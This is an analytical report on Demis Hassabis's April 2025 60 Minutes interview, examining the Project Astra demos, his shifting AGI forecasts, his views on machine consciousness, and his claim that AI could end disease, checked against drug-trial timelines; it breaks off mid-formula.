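# Demis Hassabis on 60 Minutes, April 2025: his forecast of AGI and his claims about its benefits and risks

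## The broadcast and the Project Astra demonstration

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now chairs its successor, Google DeepMind. On 20 April 2025, when he was still its chief executive, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a profile of him. In it he forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, would arrive in five to ten years. He also discussed ending disease and material scarcity, the dangers of AI, and whether a machine could be conscious. Between these answers, his interviewer, Scott Pelley, tried some of the company's prototypes.

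### The people and the programme

Hassabis was 48 at the time. He had studied at Cambridge, MIT and Harvard and had a doctorate in neuroscience, CBS News reported in a companion article, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. The combined lab builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

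On 5 August 2026, more than a year after the broadcast, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug-design company, as Pichai told staff in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In a memo quoted by Axios in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis said he made the change because AGI felt "close at hand" and he wanted time for "the big picture". Nolan and Axios both noted that the move came when Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior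 researchers had left for rival companies.

*60 Minutes* is CBS's weekly newsmagazine and has aired since 1968. Pelley joined it in 2004 and stayed until June 2026, when CBS News fired him a day after he had reportedly attacked its management at a meeting, according to Schoenbaum's *Scott Pelley fired from '60 Minutes,' deepening turmoil at CBS News* (2026). The Hassabis segment ran for 14 minutes and one second, according to the listing for 60 Minutes' *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025). The episode also included reports on bird flu and monarch butterfly migration. CBS repeated the Hassabis segment on 3 August 2025, in the episode *Demis Hassabis and Freezing the Biological Clock* (2025).

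Pelley had interviewed Hassabis before, for a long report on Google in April 2023, a few months after chatbots reached the general public. CBS News published that report as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, and its narration described "machines that can teach themselves superhuman skills". The 2025 segment was a sequel, and some of its language is similar.

The broadcast was also an edited and admiring profile. Pelley introduced Hassabis as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future". The segment mixes Hassabis's answers with Pelley's narration, and CBS News then paraphrased both in its article, so readers have to separate Hassabis's own claims from Pelley's. For example, a CBS News trailer, *Demis Hassabis*, described AGI as matching "the versatility and creativity of the human brain". Pelley's narration added "superhuman speed and knowledge", which is a good deal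 more than Hassabis's own use of the term requires.

Even his direct quotations vary a little between versions. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the opening of the CBS transcript, which ran under the headline *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"*. In that opening, Hassabis goes directly from "understanding the world around us" to his childhood. The CBS News article includes a sentence between the two, "That's what's driven me in my career", so the producers evidently cut it from the middle of his answer. The cut doesn't change the substance, but a similar one elsewhere could have removed a qualification. Other outlets quoted him less exactly. VentureBeat (2025), for example, put "squishy carbon matter" in quotation marks, but Hassabis had said "the same carbon matter with our squishy brains".

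### Project Astra, the glasses and Gemini

Project Astra is Google DeepMind's research prototype of an assistant that sees through a camera, hears and speaks. In April 2025 only a group of trusted testers had it. The app greeted Scott Pelley with "Hello, Scott. It's nice to see you again." 9to5Google reported in *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness* that the prototype kept key details from past conversations and had a ten-minute memory of the current one. Gemini Live, the public voice assistant, had no such greeting. The greeting is therefore evidence that the app had a stored record of Pelley, but it doesn't show whether the software recognized his face or read the name on the account.

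Pelley then held up artworks in front of the camera. CBS had chosen them, which made the demonstration more convincing because DeepMind could not pick examples that suited it. Astra identified the paintings and answered questions about them. But one was *Automat*, which Edward Hopper painted in 1927 and which many books and web pages reproduce with its title. The training data of a model like Gemini very probably contains many captioned copies. Because a famous picture mostly tests recognition, an unpublished painting would have been a better test of whether the system can interpret what it sees.

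For *Automat*, the app also made up a story. It described the woman at the table as "perhaps named Eleanor", melancholy under "the weight of unfulfilled dreams" on a chilly evening, "a Tuesday, perhaps". The story is fluent and suits the painting, but it follows the stock reading of Hopper as a painter of urban loneliness. It also places her in a diner, although an automat was a cafeteria that sold food from coin-operated machines. Hassabis was measured about such abilities, telling Pelley elsewhere in the interview that these systems were still "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there".

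VentureBeat reported another exchange, in which Astra was asked whether it was getting bored, and judged the reply thoughtful and sensitive to tone. The reply shows that the system can handle a socially awkward question. It is very weak evidence that Astra was or wasn't bored, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many gracious answers to that question.

The crew also tried Astra in a pair of glasses, where it recognised objects in the wearer's view and answered aloud. Pelley said in his narration that Google DeepMind was training Gemini "to not just reveal the world but to act in it", by booking tickets and shopping online, but the broadcast showed little of this. 9to5Google took this to be Project Mariner, a Google prototype that operates a web browser for its user.

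An edited segment cannot show how often these systems fail, because viewers see one success without learning the number of attempts or the error rate. If an assistant gets a task right on 30% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so a patient crew can nearly always film a success from a system that usually fails. There is no sign that CBS filmed repeated takes. A customer needs every step to work. If booking a trip takes ten steps and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that the whole booking succeeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

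Viewers had reason to care how the demonstration was done. In December 2023, Google released a promotional video in which Gemini seemed to follow live video and speech. Google then acknowledged that it had used still frames and typed prompts. A demonstration filmed by an outside crew with its own paintings is much better evidence of what the system can do.

Most of what Pelley saw has since become part of ordinary products. Google opened live camera and screen sharing in Gemini Live to all Android users the month of the broadcast, and to iPhone users in May 2025. That August, the Gemini app began drawing on earlier conversations by default. In November 2025, Google gave its highest-paying American subscribers Gemini Agent, which carries out tasks such as making reservations and stops for the user's approval before buying anything. In an early 2026 interview with Fortune, however, Hassabis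 was still only hopeful about AI-powered glasses, and one "universal assistant" across all of a person's devices was still a vision.

### The robot and the forecast for robotics

In one demonstration, a robot was asked to find the block whose colour is made by mixing yellow and blue. It had to infer "green" from its knowledge of language, locate a green block in the camera image, and move its arm accordingly. Any chatbot of 2025 could make the inference, and industrial arms had moved blocks for decades. The new system combined these abilities, so a person could give a robot a loosely worded order without programming the task beforehand.

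Based on this work, Hassabis told Pelley that robotics would have "a breakthrough moment in the next couple of years", with demonstrations of humanoid or other robots that "can start really doing useful things". That puts the breakthrough no later than about spring 2027, but the bar is fairly low, since he predicted only demonstrations of robots starting to be useful.

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that controls a robot's whole body and lets several robots work as a team, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Another model released that day, described by Hansen and Xu (2026) in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, does the kind of reasoning about physical scenes that the coloured blocks had illustrated, with more emphasis on speed and timing. According to The Next Web, in *Google's new AI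 can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the system could adapt to an unfamiliar machine within hours, but DeepMind's own figures showed that it was slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

The humanoid that The Next Web described could walk across a room and tidy up. Tidying is useful work, so a demonstration of it comes close to meeting Hassabis's forecast as he worded it, some months early. It does not show that robots are in general use. A robot that is slow and clumsy with small objects would be poor value in most homes and workplaces, and Parada said in the July announcement that most robots still ran pre-programmed or remotely operated routines.

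### Whether the programs go out onto the internet to learn

The least reliable statement in the coverage is about how these systems learn. In a paraphrase, CBS News wrote that AI systems often surprise Hassabis because they "are sent out onto the internet for months" to teach themselves and may come back with skills that nobody expected. In the quotation printed directly below it, Hassabis speaks of "what it picks up from the data" during training, says that the developers "don't program that in", and does not mention sending systems onto the internet.

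There isn't one. Before training begins, engineers assemble a very large collection of text, code, images, audio and video, much of it copied from the web by crawling software. They filter this collection, remove duplicates and store it in a data centre, and the model stays there too. Training then consists of a guessing game that the computers repeat an enormous number of times. The software shows the model a passage up to some point, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The penalty for a passage is

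L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

that is, the sum, over all its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which in fact came next. If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, the penalty for that word is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. After each batch of passages an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers slightly, in the direction that lowers the penalty.

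Developers then train the model further. People write or rank example answers, and the model practises on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result and reward success. Some of this practice may involve a web browser, and a finished model may search the web to answer a question. These uses of the web are the closest the real procedure comes to the CBS description, but developers still choose the tasks and the rewards.

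The paraphrase is about right on the months, and right that the skills can surprise the developers. Nobody writes a rule for translating French or identifying a Hopper. The ability forms as the penalty falls, and the developers find out how good it is by testing. But describing a program that roams the internet and comes back changed makes it sound like a creature with a will of its own, and leaves out the people who selected the data, set the rewards and are answerable for the result.

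Pelley's 2023 report had the same problem. He told viewers that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, said that after a little prompting it could translate all of Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, objected within days. The published documentation for PaLM, the language model in question, listed Bengali among the languages in its training data. Google replied that the model had trained on Bengali text but that nobody had trained it to translate. Both points are correct. The 2025 paraphrase loses the distinction between gaining an ability without being trained for it, which a model can do, and learning a language that is absent from its training data, which it cannot.

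### Self-awareness

Pelley asked whether Google DeepMind was working on a system that would be self-aware. CBS News reported Hassabis as answering that no present system feels self-aware or conscious. In the fuller quotation in 9to5Google, he said more tentatively that no system feels that way "to me" and that everyone should decide for themselves by talking to the chatbots. He thought machine self-awareness was theoretically possible. It was "not explicitly" a goal, he said, but it might arise anyway, because a useful assistant has to understand the difference between itself and others, which is "probably the beginning of something like self-awareness". He advised building intelligent tools first and using them to advance neuroscience before crossing that threshold. He had said much the same in the earlier *60 Minutes* interview that The Independent covered in *Google DeepMind chief says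 'there's a possibility' AI may become self-aware*, where he added that philosophers had not settled on a definition of consciousness.

Hassabis then gave two reasons why we believe other people are conscious, even though we cannot observe their experience directly. They behave as we do, and they are "running on the same substrate", a brain made of the same biological material as ours. A machine could match the behaviour but runs on silicon. He concluded that even if it did and said everything a person does, it would not necessarily have the sensation of consciousness that we have.

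The first ground, behaviour, is weaker for a chatbot than he allowed. A whimpering dog is not copying a description of pain that it has read. A language model has trained on a huge number of human descriptions of inner life, which can explain its talk of feelings, such as Astra's answer about boredom, whether or not it feels anything. If behaviour is such weak evidence here, any judgement about whether a chatbot has feelings must rest mostly on the second ground.

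In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers imagined a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour never changes, because every signal in the brain stays the same. If consciousness depends on biological material, it must be lost somewhere along the way. It could vanish suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, which is hard to believe, or fade slowly while the person, still fully rational, insists that colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers found the fading nearly as implausible as the sudden loss and concluded that consciousness depends on how the system is organised, not on its material. On this view, shared biology is a good reason to think other people are conscious only because it shows that their brains are organised like ours.

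Someone who thinks sensation depends on biology can reply that the surgeon's operation is impossible, and so proves nothing, because no chip could do everything a neuron does, including its chemistry and metabolism. Hassabis said only that the same behaviour need not mean the same sensation. Chalmers's argument is compatible with that claim about Gemini, whose organisation is very unlike a brain's. But if the argument is right, the reason for doubt is Gemini's design rather than its silicon, and that reason would not apply to a machine that copied the brain's organisation closely enough.

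## The forecast of AGI in five to ten years

### What Hassabis forecast, and for when

Most readers encountered the forecast in a paraphrase by CBS News, which wrote that AGI was "just five to 10 years away." CBS credited the prediction to Hassabis but did not quote him making it. Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO says AI could end all diseases* gave the same timeframe for a narrower goal, systems that can come up with an important scientific problem or conjecture as well as solve one.

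Hassabis probably meant both forecasts. He has long treated inventing hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI, so he would not count a system that cannot do it as AGI. But the narrower forecast could still be true and the broader one false, for example if a machine could propose an excellent conjecture in number theory but could not plan a house move.

Pelley also asked what 2030 would look like. Hassabis described a system that "really understands everything around you" and is "embedded in your everyday life", as 9to5Google quoted him. That would be a much better Project Astra, and someone could expect it by 2030 without expecting AGI by then. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, from the same month, counted him among the researchers who thought AGI would perhaps arrive this decade. Five years from the broadcast is April 2030, so this matches his forecast of five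 to ten years only if AGI comes at the very start of that window.

### The average of human knowledge

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability the human brain has because, he reasons, the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. "My definition of AGI has never changed," he said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. At the same summit, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, he also complained that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary arithmetic. He said a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness".

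When he spoke to Pelley, he thought the systems of the day fell short mainly in imagination. They were still only "the average" of what people know, and they could not yet produce a question, conjecture or hypothesis that nobody had thought of before. (His sentence came out tangled. Read literally, it has the systems unable to "go beyond" asking a novel question, which is the opposite of his point.)

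"Average" is a loose description. With a suitable prompt, a language model can write like an expert, and practice on tasks with checkable answers can take it past its human examples. Hassabis knew this from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that professionals had not found in centuries of play. He told an audience at Stanford that he had been waiting for AI to produce something novel before applying it to science (McDowell, 2026). But people had given AlphaGo the game and defined what counted as winning. Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI in which a system must invent a game as deep as Go, according to a summary by CEOInterviews, a site that indexes executives' interviews.

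The mathematics of 2026 has overtaken half of what he told Pelley. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This result concerns the permanent of a square matrix,

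perm(A) = Σ_σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n),

where the sum runs over all n! ways σ of pairing rows with columns. The more familiar determinant has exactly the same terms, but half of them carry a minus sign. The signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in roughly n³ steps. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the proofs show that it has none: the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any power of n. No average of human knowledge contained these proofs, because no human had one.

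The other half of his claim, about new questions, is harder to judge. Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing problem, and Leslie Valiant posed the one about the permanent. Once someone has posed a problem, a model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and learn which ones work, because software such as Lean can check every step. A program can also generate millions of unproved statements, but it has no comparable way to check which are worth a mathematician's time.

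Taken literally, Hassabis's claim was already too strong in 2025. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that produced conjectures about networks, and Fan Chung proved one of them in a 1988 paper. The Ramanujan Machine, which Raayoni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, proposed new formulas for constants such as π and e. The proofs of 2026 probably also involved posing intermediate claims, since long proofs depend on them. In all these cases, though, people chose the field and the kind of statement to look for, or the theorem to prove. There is no good evidence yet that a system has found a question that sends a field in a new direction. According to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview, Hassabis still thought in mid-2026 that AI's next hurdle was to start asking questions.

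Such evidence would also be slow to appear. Mathematicians took decades to learn how much depended on the local smoothing conjecture. If a model posed an equally deep conjecture this year, nobody would recognize its importance yet.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's "Einstein test" avoids that delay by using a discovery that people have already made. Engineers would train a model only on what people knew before a certain year and see whether it could reach Albert Einstein's results without help.

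Reports give different cut-off years for the test, and both are right because they belong to different versions of it. The Asia Business Daily gave 1911 in its account of the New Delhi summit, as did Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, an Indian report on a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Hassabis from October 2026. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same profile, gave 1901. With a cut-off of 1911, the model has to find general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. With a cut-off of 1901, it has to reproduce his papers of 1905, which include special relativity.

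The 1901 version looks harder. By 1911, physicists had already published special relativity, Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so a model trained on work up to that year would start with much of Einstein's work already done. A model cut off in 1901 would even lack some of the evidence Einstein had in 1905, such as Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements of the electrons that light knocks out of metal.

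Either version would be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model, so the model might fail only because it had too little to read. A success would be suspect if a later edition or a misdated scan had slipped into the collection. The questions could also reveal part of the answer. Asking what follows if light has the same speed for every observer, for example, gives the model a central premise of special relativity. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reported that a hobbyist had tried a version, and that Hassabis said in May 2026 that current systems "clearly can't" pass.

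Most physicists could not pass the test either. It requires matching the best that a human mind has ever done, which fits Hassabis's standard only if "human abilities" means everything that some human can do. Many people would call a machine AGI long before it matched Einstein. A machine that matched him could still be inconsistent, so passing the test would not be enough to meet Hassabis's own standard.

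### The exponential curve

Hassabis supported his forecast by telling Pelley that AI was on "some kind of exponential curve of improvement" and that its success was attracting attention, resources and talent, which added to the pace. Deriving a date for AGI from this also requires assuming that progress compounds, that the resources keep arriving, and that AGI doesn't depend on an idea nobody has discovered yet.

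Something in AI was certainly growing exponentially at the time. In March 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and worked out how long a task each model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at roughly an hour. If the trend held, models would reach tasks of H hours after

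7 × log₂(H) months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour, so the trend would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029. But nobody knows what length of task amounts to AGI. If it is ten months of work, the date would be almost two years later. METR's tasks also had a definite measure of success, so the trend doesn't capture the ability that Hassabis said was missing.

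Exponential spending does not necessarily produce exponential progress. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error falls roughly as computing power raised to −0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Better algorithms help, and a small drop in error can greatly improve what a model can do. Still, a field that depends on multiplying its budget will slow down when it can no longer do so. In April 2026, Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

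The assumption about missing ideas is the weakest, and Hassabis doesn't really hold it. In a December 2025 interview with Axios, he said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models (TeamDay, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*). A month later he said that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

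Breakthroughs arrive irregularly. Suppose AGI needs two of them and the field produces one every two years on average, at random. The chance of getting both within three years is then about 44%. If they come every four years on average, it is about 17%. These rates are invented, but nobody has good ones, so a forecast that depends on new ideas should be vague.

Hassabis answered at Stanford that "we can see what extra things are needed" and that all the leading laboratories were working on them. He also said that several things had arrived earlier than he expected, and singled out AI agents that had become useful in people's work. This is a better argument than the curve because it concerns specific obstacles. But researchers can know which ability is missing without knowing how to build it. They could see in 2010 that machines lacked language, and Hassabis told the same audience that the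 success of transformers at language had surprised him.

### How the forecast moved

In May 2023, Hassabis said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In January 2025, three months before the *60 Minutes* broadcast, he told the newsletter Big Technology that it was "probably a handful of years away", and in the same conversation he put it at three to five years. His forecast of five to ten years on *60 Minutes* was therefore longer than the one he had given in January.

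Over the next year he mostly kept to the longer forecast of five to ten years. He repeated it in September 2025 at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, where he also called it "nonsense" to describe chatbots as having PhD-level intelligence. He gave the same range to Axios in December, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported in January 2026 that he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest. In New Delhi in February he said "maybe in the next five to eight years", according to CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*.

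His forecasts for AGI then grew shorter. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that there was "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years", according to a transcript on the site Versolexis. At Stanford in May he said 2030, give or take a year. 澎湃新闻 reports that he said "three to five years" there, but McDowell's transcript does not contain that phrase. That summer he told the news site Semafor two to five years, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In the October profile his forecast was two to three years. "It's soon," he said there, as Kanchwala quoted him. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

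| Date of statement | Forecast | Calendar dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| April 2025 | five to ten years | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| February 2026 | five to eight years | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | by April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
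| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The range Hassabis gave in October 2026 ends six months before the range he gave in April 2025 begins. If he had kept to his earlier forecast, then 18 months later he would have given a range of three and a half to eight and a half years. Instead, the middle of his range moved from late 2032 to spring 2029.

That is hard to reconcile with something he told Stebbings. Asked whether AGI was closer than he had thought and whether his view had changed over time, he answered "Not really". He then talked about 2010, when DeepMind began and his co-founder Shane Legg was publishing forecasts on a blog. The answer is fair for the period since 2010. Legg's forecasts centred on the late 2020s, and Hassabis has often described DeepMind as a twenty-year project, which would end in 2030. But the answer is wrong for the year before the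 interview. In April 2025 he had placed AGI after April 2030, and in April 2026 he thought it very likely to come before April 2031.

Some of this movement is probably noise. The October 2026 window falls entirely inside the one he gave in January 2025, so the ranges from the year between look like a temporary departure. He was also inconsistent during that year. In July 2025, according to CEOInterviews, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, although a range of five to ten years would have started only in mid-2030. The ranges are round numbers he gave in conversation, so a difference of a year or two means little. But the change since February 2026 is larger and in one direction, and he has acknowledged it.

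### Other forecasters

Hassabis's new dates fall between those of two groups whose forecasts are about twenty years apart. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects faster progress than he does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

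The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

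These milestones differ from each other and from AGI as Hassabis defines it. A system could replace AI researchers and still be bad at diplomacy, so the AI Futures Project's 2027 milestone might come well before his. The institute's milestone depends on automating every occupation, which pushes it later, although it does not require a machine to match Einstein. But definitions are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 2029 and 2050. A machine with every human cognitive ability could learn most office jobs, so anyone who accepts Hassabis's date should expect the institute's milestone within a few years of it.

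The record of recent AI forecasts counts against the later dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. Todd was also too cautious. He predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

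Given that record, Hassabis's dates deserve more weight than the panel's, with a small discount for optimism. That discount may be too small for AGI, because Todd could only score forecasts whose dates had passed. Company leaders also disagree. Kanchwala recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was two to three years away. The period Amodei gave begins next month, while Hassabis's has nearly two years to go. Both men run or have run companies that benefit from the belief that AGI is near, though that incentive was just as strong when Hassabis was saying five to ten years.

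Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Hassabis less about the date of AGI than about its consequences. Hassabis told Pelley that AGI would "change pretty much everything about the way humans do things", and at Stanford he predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three researchers accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and that AI's performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind its performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If they are right, the consequences could come decades later than Hassabis expects, even if he is correct about 2029.

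## The end of disease and "radical abundance"

### What Hassabis said and how the headlines changed it

Hassabis told Pelley that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could perhaps cut the time "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". He added that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. Pelley asked whether that meant the end of disease. "I think that's within reach," Hassabis answered. "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

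Two days later, Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) quoted the second answer in full, but the only hedge in its headline was "could". Griffin (2025) gave a specific year in the title *Google DeepMind founder says AI could cure all disease by 2035* and told readers that AI "will be able to cure all diseases in another 10 years". Dattani and Trefethen's podcast episode on the claim is otherwise careful, but they ran the two answers together as one quotation, which hides that Pelley pressed Hassabis for the second.

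The headlines took the ten-year timeframe from the interview, though. By saying "I don't see why not", Hassabis left doubters to explain why it couldn't happen, and viewers could fairly take such a remark from a Nobel laureate as a forecast. He has since stated the goal without a date, speaking of "one day solving all disease" at Google's developer conference in May 2026, according to Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"* (2026).

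The exchange mixes four claims, each stronger than the last: AI will speed up the design of candidate drugs, approved drugs will reach patients sooner, most diseases will have a treatment, and disease will end. Hassabis speaks of ten years to design a drug, but that is roughly how long the whole process takes, including trials in people. VentureBeat took him literally and wrote of shrinking drug development from a decade to weeks.

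### What AlphaFold predicts

Hassabis's confidence comes largely from AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of up to thousands of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take years, as Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* explains. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. In November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a long-running blind test of such predictions, declared that AlphaFold's second version had solved the problem, according to the University of Cambridge. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

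DeepMind then predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. Hassabis calls this "a billion years of PhD time", counting five years for each protein. But nobody would have spent those years, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and most of the 200 million proteins belong to bacteria, plants and other organisms. The predictions also vary in quality. In DeepMind's 2021 study of human proteins, the software produced confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others lie in stretches that have no fixed shape.

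Hassabis told Pelley that knowing a protein's shape helps scientists work out its function, and from that, what goes wrong in disease. He said chemists can then design a drug that binds to the right part of the protein's surface. But chemists cannot tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient, or what else the drug will do in the body.

The schizophrenia drug that Dattani and Trefethen discuss shows why this matters. In the 1990s researchers tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease and noticed that it reduced hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, because it acts on receptors in the gut similar to the ones it acts on in the brain, so its developers shelved it. Later researchers paired it with trospium, which blocks those receptors outside the brain, and American regulators approved the combination in 2024. A perfect picture of the receptor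 would have helped the chemists, but they could not have learned from it that the drug eased hallucinations, which researchers discovered by testing it in patients.

### From a target to an approved drug

Developers begin by choosing a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, improve that molecule, and test it in cells and animals. This takes five years on average, according to a *Financial Times* interview relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind Spin-off Aims To Halve Drug Discovery Times Following Big Pharma Deals*. In that interview, in January 2024, Hassabis said cutting this to two years "would be success for us", but fifteen months later he talked to Pelley about doing it in weeks.

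Trials in people follow. The table uses figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). For phases 2 and 3, it uses the upper end of the FDA's ranges. The six months for phase 1 and the year for review are approximations.

| Stage | Purpose | Time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a promising molecule | 5 years | |
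| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Check safety and find a dose | 6 months | about 70% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Look for signs that it works | 2 years | about 33% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare it with the alternative | 4 years | 25–30% |
| Review | Regulators decide on approval | 1 year | |

Multiplying the three shares gives a drug entering phase 1 about a 6% chance of getting through phase 3. The FDA's phase 3 figure looks low. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), puts average phase 3 success at 57.8%, which would raise the result to about 13%, and she gives roughly 10% for the whole path. By any of these estimates, about nine in ten candidates fail after looking good in animals.

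The times add up to 12.5 years. If AI cut the first stage from five years to four weeks and the rest stayed the same, the total would fall to about 7.6 years, a saving of 39%. Even instant design would leave 7.5 years. If animal safety tests still needed a year, the four-week design stage would give a total of 8.6 years. Any of these would be a great achievement, but none is close to months or weeks.

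For a drug to win approval by April 2035 on this schedule, designers would have to start by about September 2027, or by about September 2026 if the animal tests take a year. Ending disease within the decade would mean starting on drugs for every untreated disease at about the same time, and nearly all of those drugs would have to work.

Trials can go faster. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and so many participants caught the virus that the results came quickly. Few of these conditions hold for diseases such as Parkinson's.

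### Whether better drugs would mean faster trials

Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for more efficient trials, was answering Dario Amodei, who had suggested that better AI-designed drugs might shorten trials to one year. Her objection, which applies equally to Hassabis, is that AI mainly improves a drug's chance of success rather than reducing the time needed to demonstrate it. Patients still have to join a trial and take the drug, and its effects still take time to show.

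Osteoporosis is her best example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can pick good drug candidates early, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. The trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because investigators have to wait for enough fractures to occur.

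A standard formula shows where such numbers come from. If h is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it, a trial with two equal groups needs about

42 / (ln h)²

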